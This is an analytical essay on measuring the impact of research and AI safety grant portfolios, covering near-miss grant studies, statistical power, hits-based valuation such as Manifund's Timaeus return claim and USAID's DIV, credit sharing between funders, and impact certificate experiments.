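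Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the winners who applied had succeeded only at the losers' rate, about 15% of all winners would have won a mid-career grant instead of 26%.

An evaluator who used follow-on funding as her leading indicator would therefore call the early grants a success, while one who used publications would find no effect. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers treated the first award as a sign of quality, though the grant may also have given winners time to write better proposals. If reviewers do defer to earlier awards, an AI safety funder that cites the money its grantees later raised as evidence of success is partly measuring its own influence on other funders.

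### Near misses who did better

A study of American scientists seems to show the opposite effect. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 for grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. It compared 561 near winners with 623 near misses, all with scores within five points of the cut-off. The groups did not differ detectably on any of ten measures of their earlier careers and backgrounds, and the scores did not bunch detectably on one side of the cut-off.

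Among those who applied for or received NIH grants again, 16.1% of the near misses' papers over the next five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person. A similar gap in highly cited papers persisted for the following five years.

In the first five years, the near misses received an average of only $0.27 million less from the NIH than the near winners, although the original grants were worth $1.3 million. The near misses apparently made up most of that $1.3 million through other NIH grants, so the study partly compares scientists who were funded at once with scientists who were funded a little later.

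Because the NIH did not always follow the scores, Wang and colleagues also made a fuzzy estimate, which put the increase in the chance of publishing a hit paper at 6.1% (p = 0.041). The p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The result could arise even if rejection improved nobody's work. A near miss led to an estimated 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years, by the same method. If the weaker scientists left, those who remained would look better on average.

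If 100 near winners publish ten papers each and 133 of the 1,000 papers are hits, their hit rate is 13.3%. If 12 scientists with no hits had dropped out at the start, the other 88 would have 133 hits among 880 papers. The hit rate would rise to 15.1%, even though those 88 had published the same papers. It would rise further if the 12 had published more papers than the rest, so the example does not show how much of the gap is due to dropout.

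Wang and colleagues tested whether dropout could explain the gap. They removed near winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with the fewest hit papers and the most publications. This raises the near winners' hit rate about as much as dropout plausibly could have raised the near misses' rate. The near misses still had a higher rate. Assuming rejection did not also keep some people in the system who would otherwise have left, dropout probably does not explain the whole gap.

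The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Near misses were slightly more likely to move into fashionable topics, but neither this nor changes in their collaborators or institutions explained their better results. The study suggests that failure may have taught them something or made them work harder, though neither could be observed.

The comparison leaves out applicants who gave up, so it does not show that rejecting people is good for research. The near misses who stayed had a hit rate about 21% higher than the near winners who stayed. If 90% of near winners and 78% of near misses stayed, the near misses would produce about 5% more hit papers per original applicant (1.21 × 78 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.05). If only 60% and 48% stayed, they would produce about 3% fewer.

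### Too few applicants to detect hits

These studies measured fairly common outcomes, such as publishing a paper or winning another grant. A speculative funder mostly wants to know whether its money produces more hits. Hits are rarer, so a study would need far more applicants to detect a difference.

Suppose 5% of near misses achieve a hit without the money and 10% of near winners achieve one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs *n* people in each group:

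n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two hit rates and *m* is their average. With *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.075, this is (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people in each group.

That figure assumes a simple comparison between groups chosen by lottery. Regression discontinuity also has to estimate the slope on each side of the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly, this quadruples the variance of the estimate at the cut-off, so the study needs four times as many applicants. It needs more still if rejected applicants get money from other funders, because the two groups then differ less.

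| Comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Hit rates of 5% and 10%, simple comparison | 435 |
| The same, if 30% of rejected applicants find equally useful money elsewhere | 970 |
| Hit rates of 5% and 10%, with a line fitted on each side | 1,740 |
| 60% and 72% still working in the field, simple comparison | 240 |

If a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants were close calls, a study would have 205 narrowly funded applications. Even if it also had 205 narrowly rejected ones and didn't need to estimate how the hit rate varies with application score, it could reliably detect an effect only if funding raised the hit rate from 5% to at least about 13%.

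Adding up the value of the results instead of counting hits would make the comparison even less reliable. Suppose there are 200 people on each side of the cut-off, and one of the 400 founds an organisation worth $100 million while the rest achieve almost nothing. The grants would appear to be worth $500,000 each if the founder was just above the cut-off, and to do $500,000 of harm each if she was just below it.

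### The marginal grant and the best grant

Even with thousands of applicants, regression discontinuity would estimate only the effect of grants near the cut-off. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $40,000, for a total of $4 million. One grant that every manager loved is worth $20 million and the others are worth nothing. The estimate would correctly show that the marginal grants achieved nothing, although the portfolio returned five times its cost.

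A donor deciding whether to give the fund more money may care more about the marginal grants. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that extra money would go to projects about as good as, or slightly worse than, those it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Finding that such grants achieved nothing would be a good reason to withhold extra money but not to close the fund.

How far the result applies to the other grants depends on whether scores predict outcomes. In Howell's study the rankings did not predict them, so the marginal winners were probably about as good as the top-ranked ones. If a speculative funder's scores are equally uninformative, its hits are as likely to be near the cut-off as anywhere else above it. The marginal grants would then be a reasonable guide to the portfolio, but the funder would have little basis for claiming that it can spot hits.

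### What a study of AI safety grants could use

Sempere's review of Long-Term Future Fund grants, Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp and the MATS alumni surveys all followed people who received funding or a place in the program. Comparing them with narrowly rejected applicants would also require the funder's private application records.

The Long-Term Future Fund could evidently identify its close calls, since it published a list of nine based on grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. It did not reveal its decisions, and it fictionalised the cases to protect the applicants, so they cannot serve as data. They range from $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret to $175,000 for three years of a PhD, and another would pay a lawyer to finish a book. It would be hard for a study to find one measure of success that suits all three.

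The real records would have to include how each manager voted before they discussed an application, because the verdicts they agreed on already reflect the funding decision. Where only one manager handled an application, she could have moved a favourite above the funding cutoff.

Partial grants also complicate the comparison. A reader of the list asked whether the fund often paid for a minimal version of a project, as it had for the forecasting site Metaculus. If some applicants near the cut-off get half their budget, the analyst should still group applicants by their original scores and treat the amount they received as part of the result.

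The study should measure the same outcomes in both groups three years later, such as whether someone works in AI safety, has published research or has founded an organisation. Public records are more reliable than a survey, because rejected applicants have little reason to reply to the funder that turned them down. The analyst should also trace people who left the field, since the American study shows how much dropout can distort a comparison of those who stayed. Whoever judges the applicants' work should not know who was funded.

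The most testable claim is probably that small grants keep people in the field. EA Funds argues that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. This is plausible, because the Dutch and American studies both found that narrow rejection discouraged people from applying again. An effect on whether people stay is also much easier to detect than a change in the hit rate. Training programmes such as MATS may be the best place to test for it, because everyone they accept receives much the same thing.

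A funder could also make future comparisons much easier by drawing lots among the applications it considers equally good. The analyst would then not have to estimate a slope, and would need about 435 people in each group instead of 1,740 to detect the same rise in the hit rate. The managers lose nothing by choosing this way if they cannot tell which of these applications are better.

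## Adding up a portfolio whose value rests on a few grants

A study of close calls may leave out a portfolio's best grants. To judge the whole portfolio, an evaluator has to value those grants and compare the total with everything the funder spent.

### Splitting up the expected value

Before anyone knows the results, a portfolio's expected value is the sum of the expected values of its grants:

expected value = Σ (probability of success × benefit if successful × counterfactual share)

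Suppose a funder spends $2 million on 20 grants and makes these estimates:

| Grant | Probability | Benefit if successful | Counterfactual share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for deceptive AI systems | 1% | $2 billion | 25% | $5.0 million |
| Campaign for a new law | 5% | $100 million | 40% | $2.0 million |
| Training programme | 20% | $10 million | 50% | $1.0 million |
| Textbook | 50% | $2 million | 60% | $0.6 million |
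| Sixteen other grants | | | | $1.4 million |
| Total | | | | $10.0 million |

The funder can show how concentrated the value is by sorting the grants by expected value and dividing the sum of the largest few by the total. Here the top grant supplies 50% of the expected value, the top two supply 70% and the top three 80%. The funder should also report the return if the best grant produces nothing. This portfolio is worth $5 for each dollar spent, or $2.50 if the test, its top grant, is worthless.

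An error in the top line matters far more than an error lower down. If the test's true chance of success is 0.1%, the total falls to $5.5 million, whereas correcting a tenfold overestimate of the chance of finishing the textbook would reduce it by only $540,000. The top line is also the one the funder is most likely to have overestimated, because of the optimizer's curse.

A grant's share of the expected value can be very different from its share of the eventual results. If the grants are independent, there is a 94% chance that both the test and the campaign fail, and the portfolio then delivers none of the benefits that made up 70% of its expected value. In a portfolio of 20 identical long shots, each grant accounts for 5% of the expected value, but if only one succeeds, it produces all of the actual value.

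### Counting the successes against the full cost

After the results are in, an evaluator can value the clear successes, count every other grant as zero, and divide by the cost of the whole portfolio:

lower bound = Σ (net benefit of each clear success × funder's share of the credit) ÷ cost of all grants and administration

This saves her from valuing dozens of obscure grants. She still includes the cost of the failures, so choosing only the successes isn't the cherry-picking it would normally be.

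The result is a lower bound only if the uncounted grants did no net harm, the evaluator did not overstate the benefits or the funder's credit for them, and the costs include every failed grant and the staff who selected grants. Suppose a fund spends $3 million on grants and $500,000 on staff, and its share of the clear successes is worth $4 million. The ratio of benefits to costs is 4 ÷ 3.5, or 1.14. If one of the uncounted grants did $1 million of harm and the rest had no effect, the true ratio is 3 ÷ 3.5, or 0.86, which means the fund spent more than its net benefits were worth.

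### Development Innovation Ventures

The fullest example of this method comes from foreign aid. In 2010 USAID, the American government's aid agency, launched Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which gave small grants to test new ideas and larger ones to expand those that worked. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded DIV, studied its early portfolio with three colleagues. Kremer summarised the results in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023).

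The portfolio had 43 awards to 41 innovations, including solar power, voter report cards and a hand-washing device. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine innovations reached more than a million people, and five of those had good enough data to estimate their value. The five were software for community health workers, low-cost reading glasses, road safety stickers, water treatment dispensers, and a digital attendance monitoring system.

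Kremer and his colleagues estimated DIV's share of the five innovations' net benefits through 2019 at $281 million after discounting. The whole portfolio, including administration, cost $16 million. DIV therefore produced at least $17 of benefit for each dollar spent, even counting the benefits of the other 36 innovations as zero.

The glasses show how the calculation works. They correct the loss of near vision that comes with age, and a study found that they made tea pickers 22% more productive. Kremer and his colleagues cautiously halved this to 11% and applied it to 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries. DIV had paid $430,000, or 5% of the money invested in developing the innovation, so they gave it 5% of the credit, worth $31.8 million. For the road safety stickers, which urge passengers in Kenyan minibuses to object to dangerous driving, they gave DIV 28% of the credit, worth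 $2.6 million.

These two innovations account for only $34.4 million of the $281 million, but this is already about twice the cost of the portfolio. The next table shows how far the ratio falls under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| As reported | $17 |
| Cost is the $19.3 million total value of the awards | $15 |
| DIV deserves half the credit it took | $9 |
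| The researchers' initial estimate | $5 |
| Only the glasses and stickers count | $2.10 |
| DIV deserves a tenth of the credit it took | $1.80 |

The ratio rose from 5 to 17 when the researchers updated their impact estimates and included more kinds of benefit. The fund closed when USAID was dismantled, and its independent successor, the DIV Fund, now advertises a return of $39 per dollar in *Let's shape the future of global development*. A lower bound can rise without the earlier figure being wrong, but such large changes show how much the result depends on what the researchers choose to value and how.

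A weakness in the benefit estimates is that their evidence often came from an earlier form of the innovation than the one that spread. For example, the gains of tea pickers may be weak evidence of how much other people who bought glasses gained. For the dispensers, usage is a concern because GiveWell found a shortfall among those it funded.

The rule for sharing credit is a bigger limitation. Kremer says that it avoids double-counting across funders but does not measure the counterfactual. DIV provided 5% of the money for the glasses. If another funder would have replaced that money, DIV changed almost nothing, but if the project would have collapsed without it, DIV deserves all the credit. The ratio of 17 is therefore not strictly a lower bound on the difference DIV made. But DIV would still have covered its costs if only 6% of the benefits credited to it had depended on its money, which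 leaves a wide margin for error.

Kremer also disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had been involved in developing some of the innovations. An outside team could check the calculation by redoing it with its own credit rule.

### When one innovation supplies most of the benefit

The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same approach to 38 innovations the fund backed between 2015 and 2018. Five of them returned $5 for each dollar the fund spent on all 38, after discounting. The table gives their benefits through 2022, before discounting.

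| Innovation | Net benefit | Share credited to the fund | Credited benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development Media International | $526 million | 65% | $343 million |
| One Acre Fund | $710 million | 10% | $71 million |
| Paga | $157 million | 39% | $61 million |
| Lively Minds | $99 million | 62% | $61 million |
| Educational Initiatives | $188 million | 25% | $47 million |

Development Media International, which broadcasts radio messages about family planning, accounts for 59% of the credited benefit. One Acre Fund, which serves small farmers, produced more benefit in total, but the Global Innovation Fund took much less of the credit for it. If the Global Innovation Fund had also taken 10% of the credit for the radio messages, its total credited benefit would have halved and the ratio would have fallen to about 2.5.

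The fund usually took credit for an innovation in proportion to its share of the development costs. Where it could not separate those costs, and believed that the innovation would have failed or struggled without the funding round, it used its share of that round instead. It acknowledges that there is no single correct way to allocate credit.

New evidence can also lower benefits that have already been counted, as it did for GiveWell's vitamin A grant, so the fund's ratio could fall even though the fund expects it only to rise as more innovations mature.

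The lower bounds of 17 for DIV and 5 for the Global Innovation Fund do not show which portfolio did better. A fund with a lower bound of 5 might have a true return of 50 if most of its successes are hard to value, while one with a lower bound of 17 might have a true return of 18.

### A $143,000 stake valued at $7.6 million

Manifund defended its AI safety regranting with a similar argument while raising money for its 2026 programme. It wrote that a few successes can prove the value of the whole, because giving is hits-based. Its main example is Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks develop during training.

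Timaeus began as a six-month project and received its first funding, $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, in August 2023. It raised $599,700 that year, including a larger grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

Manifund (2026) imagined that the early donors had bought shares in Timaeus. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

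Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the base is counted, Timaeus's 20% is $21.6 million, the return is 36-fold, and the stake is worth about $5.15 million, just below Manifund's regranting budget. Leaving out all the conditional money is strict, though, and including about $1 million of it would bring the stake up to that budget.

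Dilution is a more serious omission. Manifund assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares each year, but every new sale would shrink the earlier donors' stakes. If the fraction was 20%, the $599,700 bought 20% of Timaeus in 2023, including 4.8% for the regrantors. After three more annual rounds, they would own 4.8% × 0.8³, or about 2.4%. In the last round $32 million buys 20%, so Timaeus would be worth $160 million (by coincidence, the size of Resolution's whole grant) and the regrantors' stake about $3.9 million. Their stake would be worth less than $5.2 million if Timaeus sold more than about 12% in each round.

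| Change to Manifund's calculation | Return | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million base | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| Allow for 20% dilution in three later rounds | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| Make both changes | 18 times | $2.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% of the grant | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Credit Timaeus with four-sevenths of the grant | 152 times | $21.8 million |

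The last row reflects Resolution's founding team, which its launch announcement lists as four people from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant because Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, might deserve much of the credit. That share is cautious given that Timaeus supplied four of the seven founders, but nobody knows how much Coefficient Giving would have given Irving without Timaeus.

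### Counting other funders' money as a benefit

Even if Manifund had chosen every number correctly, its calculation would treat an input as a result, because the $160 million is the cost of research that may or may not make AI safer. Suppose one funder gives a project $1 million, a second then gives it $10 million and a third gives it $100 million, but the project discovers nothing. By Manifund's method, the first two funders would still have made large gains.

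Follow-on funding reflects what other funders believe about a project. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so the valuation here depends on one funder's judgment. Earlier awards may also influence later funders, as Bol and colleagues suggested for Dutch science.

The amount also depends on how much money is available. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety were on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. By this measure, an organisation that merely kept its share of that money would appear to have earned its early donors a sixfold return before dilution.

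Manifund favors the measure because it thinks charities lack a useful mechanism that start-ups have. Investors who back a good company early make money and can invest more, while a donor who makes a good early grant gains little influence over later ones. Funders may also wait, hoping someone else will pay. A visible return on early grants could reward donors who move first and help others decide whom to trust with money.

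The measure also accounts for timing, which a list of grantees leaves out. Two funds can claim to have supported MATS, but Manifund thinks the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than a marginal donation today. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, said the regrants let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund argues that even three months could matter a lot, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research.

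These are good reasons to use follow-on funding as a leading indicator, especially if later funders have examined the work itself. They do not justify treating $7.6 million of imaginary shares as a measure of benefit to the world and comparing it with the $5.2 million actually spent.

### Manifund's other successes

Manifund listed five other successes alongside Timaeus:

| Regrant | Amount | What followed |
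|---|---|---|
| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | He founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | They built tools that interpretability researchers widely use |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI systems | $190,000 | It became the standard test for research on making models forget such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a media outlet | $38,000 | It grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
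| Apollo Research | $335,000 | It grew from eight people to about forty and tests models for AI companies |

Together with Timaeus, these successes received about $741,000, or 14% of the regranting budget. A lower bound on the portfolio's value could reasonably count the other 86% as zero, but it would still need a value for each success. Use by other researchers is closer to a final result than money raised, but nobody has estimated the value of the research that Neuronpedia's tools or the WMDP test made possible.

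For Apollo Research, Manifund estimated a return of about ten times, based on its own guess that Apollo raised roughly $20 million from investors in 2026. Manifund considers this regrant less exciting than some of the others because other funders had already provided about $2 million. Unlike the Timaeus calculation, this estimate also depends on investors' expectations of profit. They could pay a high price because they expect Apollo to sell a useful product, whether or not it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

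If lowering the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, as in the earlier example, the regrants together would have to lower it by only about one in 650 million to repay the cost of the whole programme. They may well have done so, but we can't tell from the list.

### Sharing credit between funders

Apollo's early funders and the programmes that helped its founders could each claim full credit for it. Suppose two funders each give $6 million to a project worth $10 million that would have failed if either grant had been missing. Each can correctly claim that $10 million of benefit depended on its $6 million, but together they spent $12 million to produce that $10 million.

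If either funder would instead have paid the full $12 million alone, neither grant changed whether the project happened. Both funders would then report a benefit of zero, although the project produced $10 million.

Dividing the credit in proportion to spending gives each funder $5 million in both cases. So does the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much each funder adds across every possible order of joining. Both rules make the shares add up to the total, so they are suitable for judging a group of funders. A single donor deciding whether to give also needs to know what would happen without her money. An evaluator should therefore report the divided credit and the counterfactual estimate separately.

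For Timaeus, the two could differ a lot. The regrantors supplied 24% of the money it raised in 2023, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 later that autumn. If that grant would have come without the regrants, they gave Timaeus a head start of some months.

### How little the number of hits reveals

Kremer advises funders to judge a portfolio as a whole and warns that counting its successes can mislead. Part of the problem is chance. If each of *n* independent grants has a probability *p* of being a hit, the expected number of hits is *np* and its standard deviation is:

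√(np(1 − p))

A portfolio of 100 grants will produce 5 hits, plus or minus about 2, if the hit rate is 5%, and 10 hits, plus or minus 3, if it is 10%. Seven hits would be about 11% likely at the lower rate and 9% likely at the higher one, so that result barely helps tell the two rates apart.

The DIV portfolio leaves similar uncertainty even though many of its innovations spread. Nine of the 41 reached a million people, which is a hit rate of 22% if that reach counts as a hit. The method that Open Philanthropy used for its forecasting dashboard gives a 90% interval from about 13% to 34%. Kremer found that 17% of pilots and 25% of larger tests reached a million people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

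The total value of a portfolio is even less predictable than its number of hits, because hits differ in size. When hits are rare, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its expected value, is roughly:

√((1 + c²) ÷ expected number of hits)

Here *c* is the standard deviation of a hit's value divided by its mean. With five expected hits of equal size, *c* is zero and the result is 45%. If the hits' values are instead lognormal, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the result is about 330%. Two funders with identical strategies could then differ greatly in what they achieve.

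Selective publication makes this worse, because a fund with one spectacular grant has a strong reason to publish a calculation like Manifund's, while a fund without one will probably publish nothing. If 20 equally skilled funds each had an independent 5% chance of making such a grant, the chance that at least one could advertise a remarkable return would be 64%.

### Harm that the sum leaves out

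The uncounted innovations would need to have done $265 million of harm to bring the DIV portfolio's benefits down to its cost, which is a large margin. For Manifund, even if the $7.6 million were a real benefit, $2.4 million of net harm elsewhere in the portfolio would cancel the surplus.

Harm may also come from a grant's success. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen a shortage of experienced alignment researchers by recruiting people whom other groups need. It also plans to automate much of its research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one of the team's researchers expects Resolution to avoid automation work that might improve AI systems' general abilities. But he and his colleagues do not want their joining to count as an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

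Few AI safety grants have a measured benefit, and fewer have a measured harm. An evaluator can still list the grants that might plausibly have done harm, make a high estimate of that harm, and subtract it from the portfolio's benefit before dividing by the cost. If nobody can defend such an estimate, she should state how much harm would lower the benefit-cost ratio to 1 and let readers judge whether that much is likely.

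## Impact certificates and paying for results afterwards

Manifund calculated its return on Timaeus as if the early donors had bought shares. Impact certificates let donors buy something close to real shares, a tradable claim to the credit for a project's results. An investor buys certificates from the people who run a project, which funds the work. Once the results are in, another funder judges them and, if it values them, buys the certificates from the investor. This is called retroactive funding, because the funder pays for work already done. Other investors use the price it paid to decide which projects to back next.

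In Manifund's example, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a project's certificates. A foundation later values the results at $18,000 and buys that half for $9,000. If the project had failed, the investor would have lost the $3,000 and the foundation would have spent nothing. The foundation judges the project in hindsight, while the investor makes the prediction and takes the risk. Scott Alexander's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives this as the main attraction.

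People who sell certificates give up the credit. The blogger Ben Kuhn, in *Explaining impact purchases*, told readers to regard one of his posts as only half as good a deed as before, because he had sold the other half. Like other rules for sharing credit, this rule prevents double-counting but doesn't measure the counterfactual.

### The price of a success

The payment for a success also has to cover the investor's failures. Suppose each project costs $10,000 and one in ten succeeds. An investor who backs ten of them spends $100,000 and has one success to sell, so she breaks even only if the later funder pays $100,000 for it. If she has to wait three years and requires 15% a year, the price rises to $100,000 × 1.15³, or about $152,000. In general:

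payment per success = cost × (1 + annual return)^years ÷ (chance of success × chance that somebody buys)

| Assumption | Payment needed per success |
|---|---|
| One in ten succeeds, no wait | $100,000 |
| Three-year wait at 15% a year | $152,000 |
| The same, with a 50% chance that no buyer appears | $304,000 |
| Ten-year wait, certain buyer | $405,000 |
| Ten-year wait, certain buyer, one in 100 succeeds | $4.0 million |

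A funder that made the ten grants itself would spend $100,000 per success, but three years earlier. If it could earn 5% a year, that money would grow to about $116,000, so using investors costs it an extra $36,000 per success. The arrangement saves the funder money only if the investors' projects succeed more than about 13% of the time, or if judging finished work is much cheaper than judging proposals. Cautious investors may also want a return of more than 15% a year, since someone who backs ten of these projects has a 35% chance of losing everything.

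Certificate prices can serve as forecasts. If a successful project's certificates will sell for $100,000 in total and investors now value them at $20,000, they are acting as if the project has a 20% chance of success, ignoring any discount for the wait. *Certificate of impact* describes a similar proposal, in which a "Results Oracle" rewards a project by supporting the price of its token, so people who trade the token are predicting the reward. An evaluator could score these prices as Open Philanthropy scored its investigators' forecasts. But the prices predict what the judge will pay, so they are only as good a guide to a project's benefits as the judge is.

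### The Impact Purchase

An early trial had buyers but no investors. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to buy certificates for finished work in ten rounds of $1,000. Sellers named the lowest price at which they would be willing to undo the good their projects had done. Christiano and Grace then estimated each project's impact and chose the best value through an auction designed to reward honest prices.

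The opening round received eight submissions. According to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the buyers declined to evaluate three of them. They could not separate the contribution of teaching or arranging translations from other people's work, and the value of mentoring seemed too hard to assess. They paid $600 for half the credit for Kuhn's post about donation matching, and $400 for 3% of the credit for Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of an online Harry Potter novel.

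Their unit was a dollar of extra donations from the effective altruism community. They guessed that a full understanding of donation matching would raise an extra $6,000 a year for three years and that Kuhn's post supplied a thirtieth of it, so they valued the post at $6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600. They valued the parties at $15 for each of 1,300 guests and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, or about $5,000. They used these figures only to compare projects, so an error that affected every project equally would not matter. But if each guest was worth $5 instead of $15, the parties were worth a third as much relative to the post.

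Attribution became harder in the next round. The buyers valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000 and paid $1,000 for one-seventieth of it. In *Impact purchase round 2*, they valued the wider Melbourne community at $100,000 a year for at least five years and credited the formal group with 10% of this, based on a vague impression from a few conversations. A round later, they bought more at a price that implied a total value of $119,000 for the founding, while another buyer, Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid a price that implied $50,000.

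By December they had spent only half of the $10,000. To spend the rest, they announced a simpler last round, in which sellers would send one sentence and a price and might then haggle. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) explains that the honest auction had taken both sides too much effort. The auction also stopped working properly once there were several buyers and rounds, because a seller who accepted a low price could expect lower offers later.

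One reader asked why Christiano and Grace paid full price. He argued that if the prospect of payment makes a project only 10% more likely, a buyer should pay 10% of its value. They were buying work such as the founding of the Melbourne group in 2013, which an offer made in 2015 could not have caused. The purchases could do good mainly by encouraging later projects, and a total budget of $10,000 was unlikely to persuade many people to start one.

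### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism, a network that handles transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had far more to spend. It uses its own token, OP, to reward people who have provided free software, education and other public goods. In late 2023 its third round offered 30 million OP, then worth about $53 million, according to Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects*.

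Some members wanted to exclude applicants with other funding, such as venture capital, and reward people who worked for free. The dispute showed that payments could be meant to reward past work or to influence future work. Having investors doesn't change how much good a developer's software has already done, but it may greatly affect whether a reward changes what she does next.

In its seventh budget season, Optimism moved from having citizens judge projects to having them vote on algorithms that would score the projects. *Retro Funding S7*, by cerv1.eth, explains this vote and presents the options for application builders. The aim was to reward measured use, growth in the money users had deposited, and support for links between related networks. Optimism's *Retro Funding* sets out a separate programme for tools such as compilers and debuggers.

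The budget for Season 7 was 16 million OP. The Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended at most 5 million, citing difficult markets and the need to show that the programme was effective in the long run. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* reports that Optimism then paused the programme after the Season 7 rounds. According to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9*, there will be no new rounds for at least 12 months, and a proposal is planned to use some or all of the reserved tokens for other purposes.

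Optimism attributes the pause to a new focus on business customers and on its core software. *Governance Review #81* (Gonzalez, 2026) also describes a shift from experimentation to execution. The pause is therefore only weak evidence about whether the rewards worked, though it is stronger evidence of the risk to anyone who had started building in the hope of a later reward.

### The mini-grants market

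The 2023 trial by Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site linked to Manifund, included investors. The organisers promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on certificates for forecasting projects, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. About six months later, five judges valued each project and the organisers offered the median valuation.

The medians added up to $21,125, and only one project made money for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports a final total of about $31,000, with three of the 18 projects profitable. Some of that money went to founders who had kept certificates, so investors as a group lost at least $2,000.

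| Project | Investors paid | Investors received |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| Manifolio, a tool for choosing the size of bets | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Study of forecasts of long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The three profitable projects received about 83% of all the payments, including the founders' shares. The classes returned 25 times the investment after attracting 60 students instead of the expected ten. Alexander roughly calculated that the classes would be worth $100,000 if a few of those students went on to donate or do valuable work. He suspected this estimate was too generous, and most of the judges chose figures between $5,000 and $10,000.

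Using the median protected the organisers from one judge's enthusiasm. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the five judges, put a value of $50,000 on an Indian project that was building its own impact market for investigative journalism. The other four gave it relatively low figures, and the median was $1,000. If the organisers had paid the mean, the project would have received $10,000 even if the other four had valued it at zero. For a project that might be a hit, the choice between median and mean can affect the payment more than anything the judges learn about the project.

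The project was also unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered the founder and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Waiting made sense only if they thought the chance of earning the maximum was above 10%.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten, partly because he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market, and the judges struggled to see what it added. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a news site built on forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the organisers later thought it was worth $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

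### Paying as if for a proposal

In 2024, Alexander funded 34 of the 351 proposals to ACX Grants and invited others to join Manifund's next market, which opened with 44 projects. Astral Codex Ten explains that a market paying real profits would have needed approval from the US securities regulator. The 2023 trial had avoided this by admitting only wealthy investors. The 2024 market let anyone invest, but investors could only donate their winnings, so a 15% return could no longer attract people who wanted the money for themselves.

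Five funders agreed to consider buying certificates: the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and its two sister funds for animal welfare and effective altruism infrastructure. Manifund told investors that these funders would value past work as they would a prospective grant, adjusted for its chance of success. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well. If an investor paid for the conference instead and it went well, the fund would pay $20,000 ÷ 0.5, or $40,000. Across many such conferences, the fund would spend the same as if it had made the grants itself.

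This rule requires prediction again, because the buyer has to estimate how likely success was beforehand. A conference that went well may seem in hindsight to have been 80% likely to succeed. The fund would then pay only $25,000, and investors who spent $20,000 on each conference would get back an average of $12,500.

The rule also bases the payment on the grant the project would have needed. Read literally, it pays no more for a conference that leads to a major discovery than for one that merely goes well. An evaluator who added up these payments would learn roughly what the portfolio should have cost, but not how much good it did.

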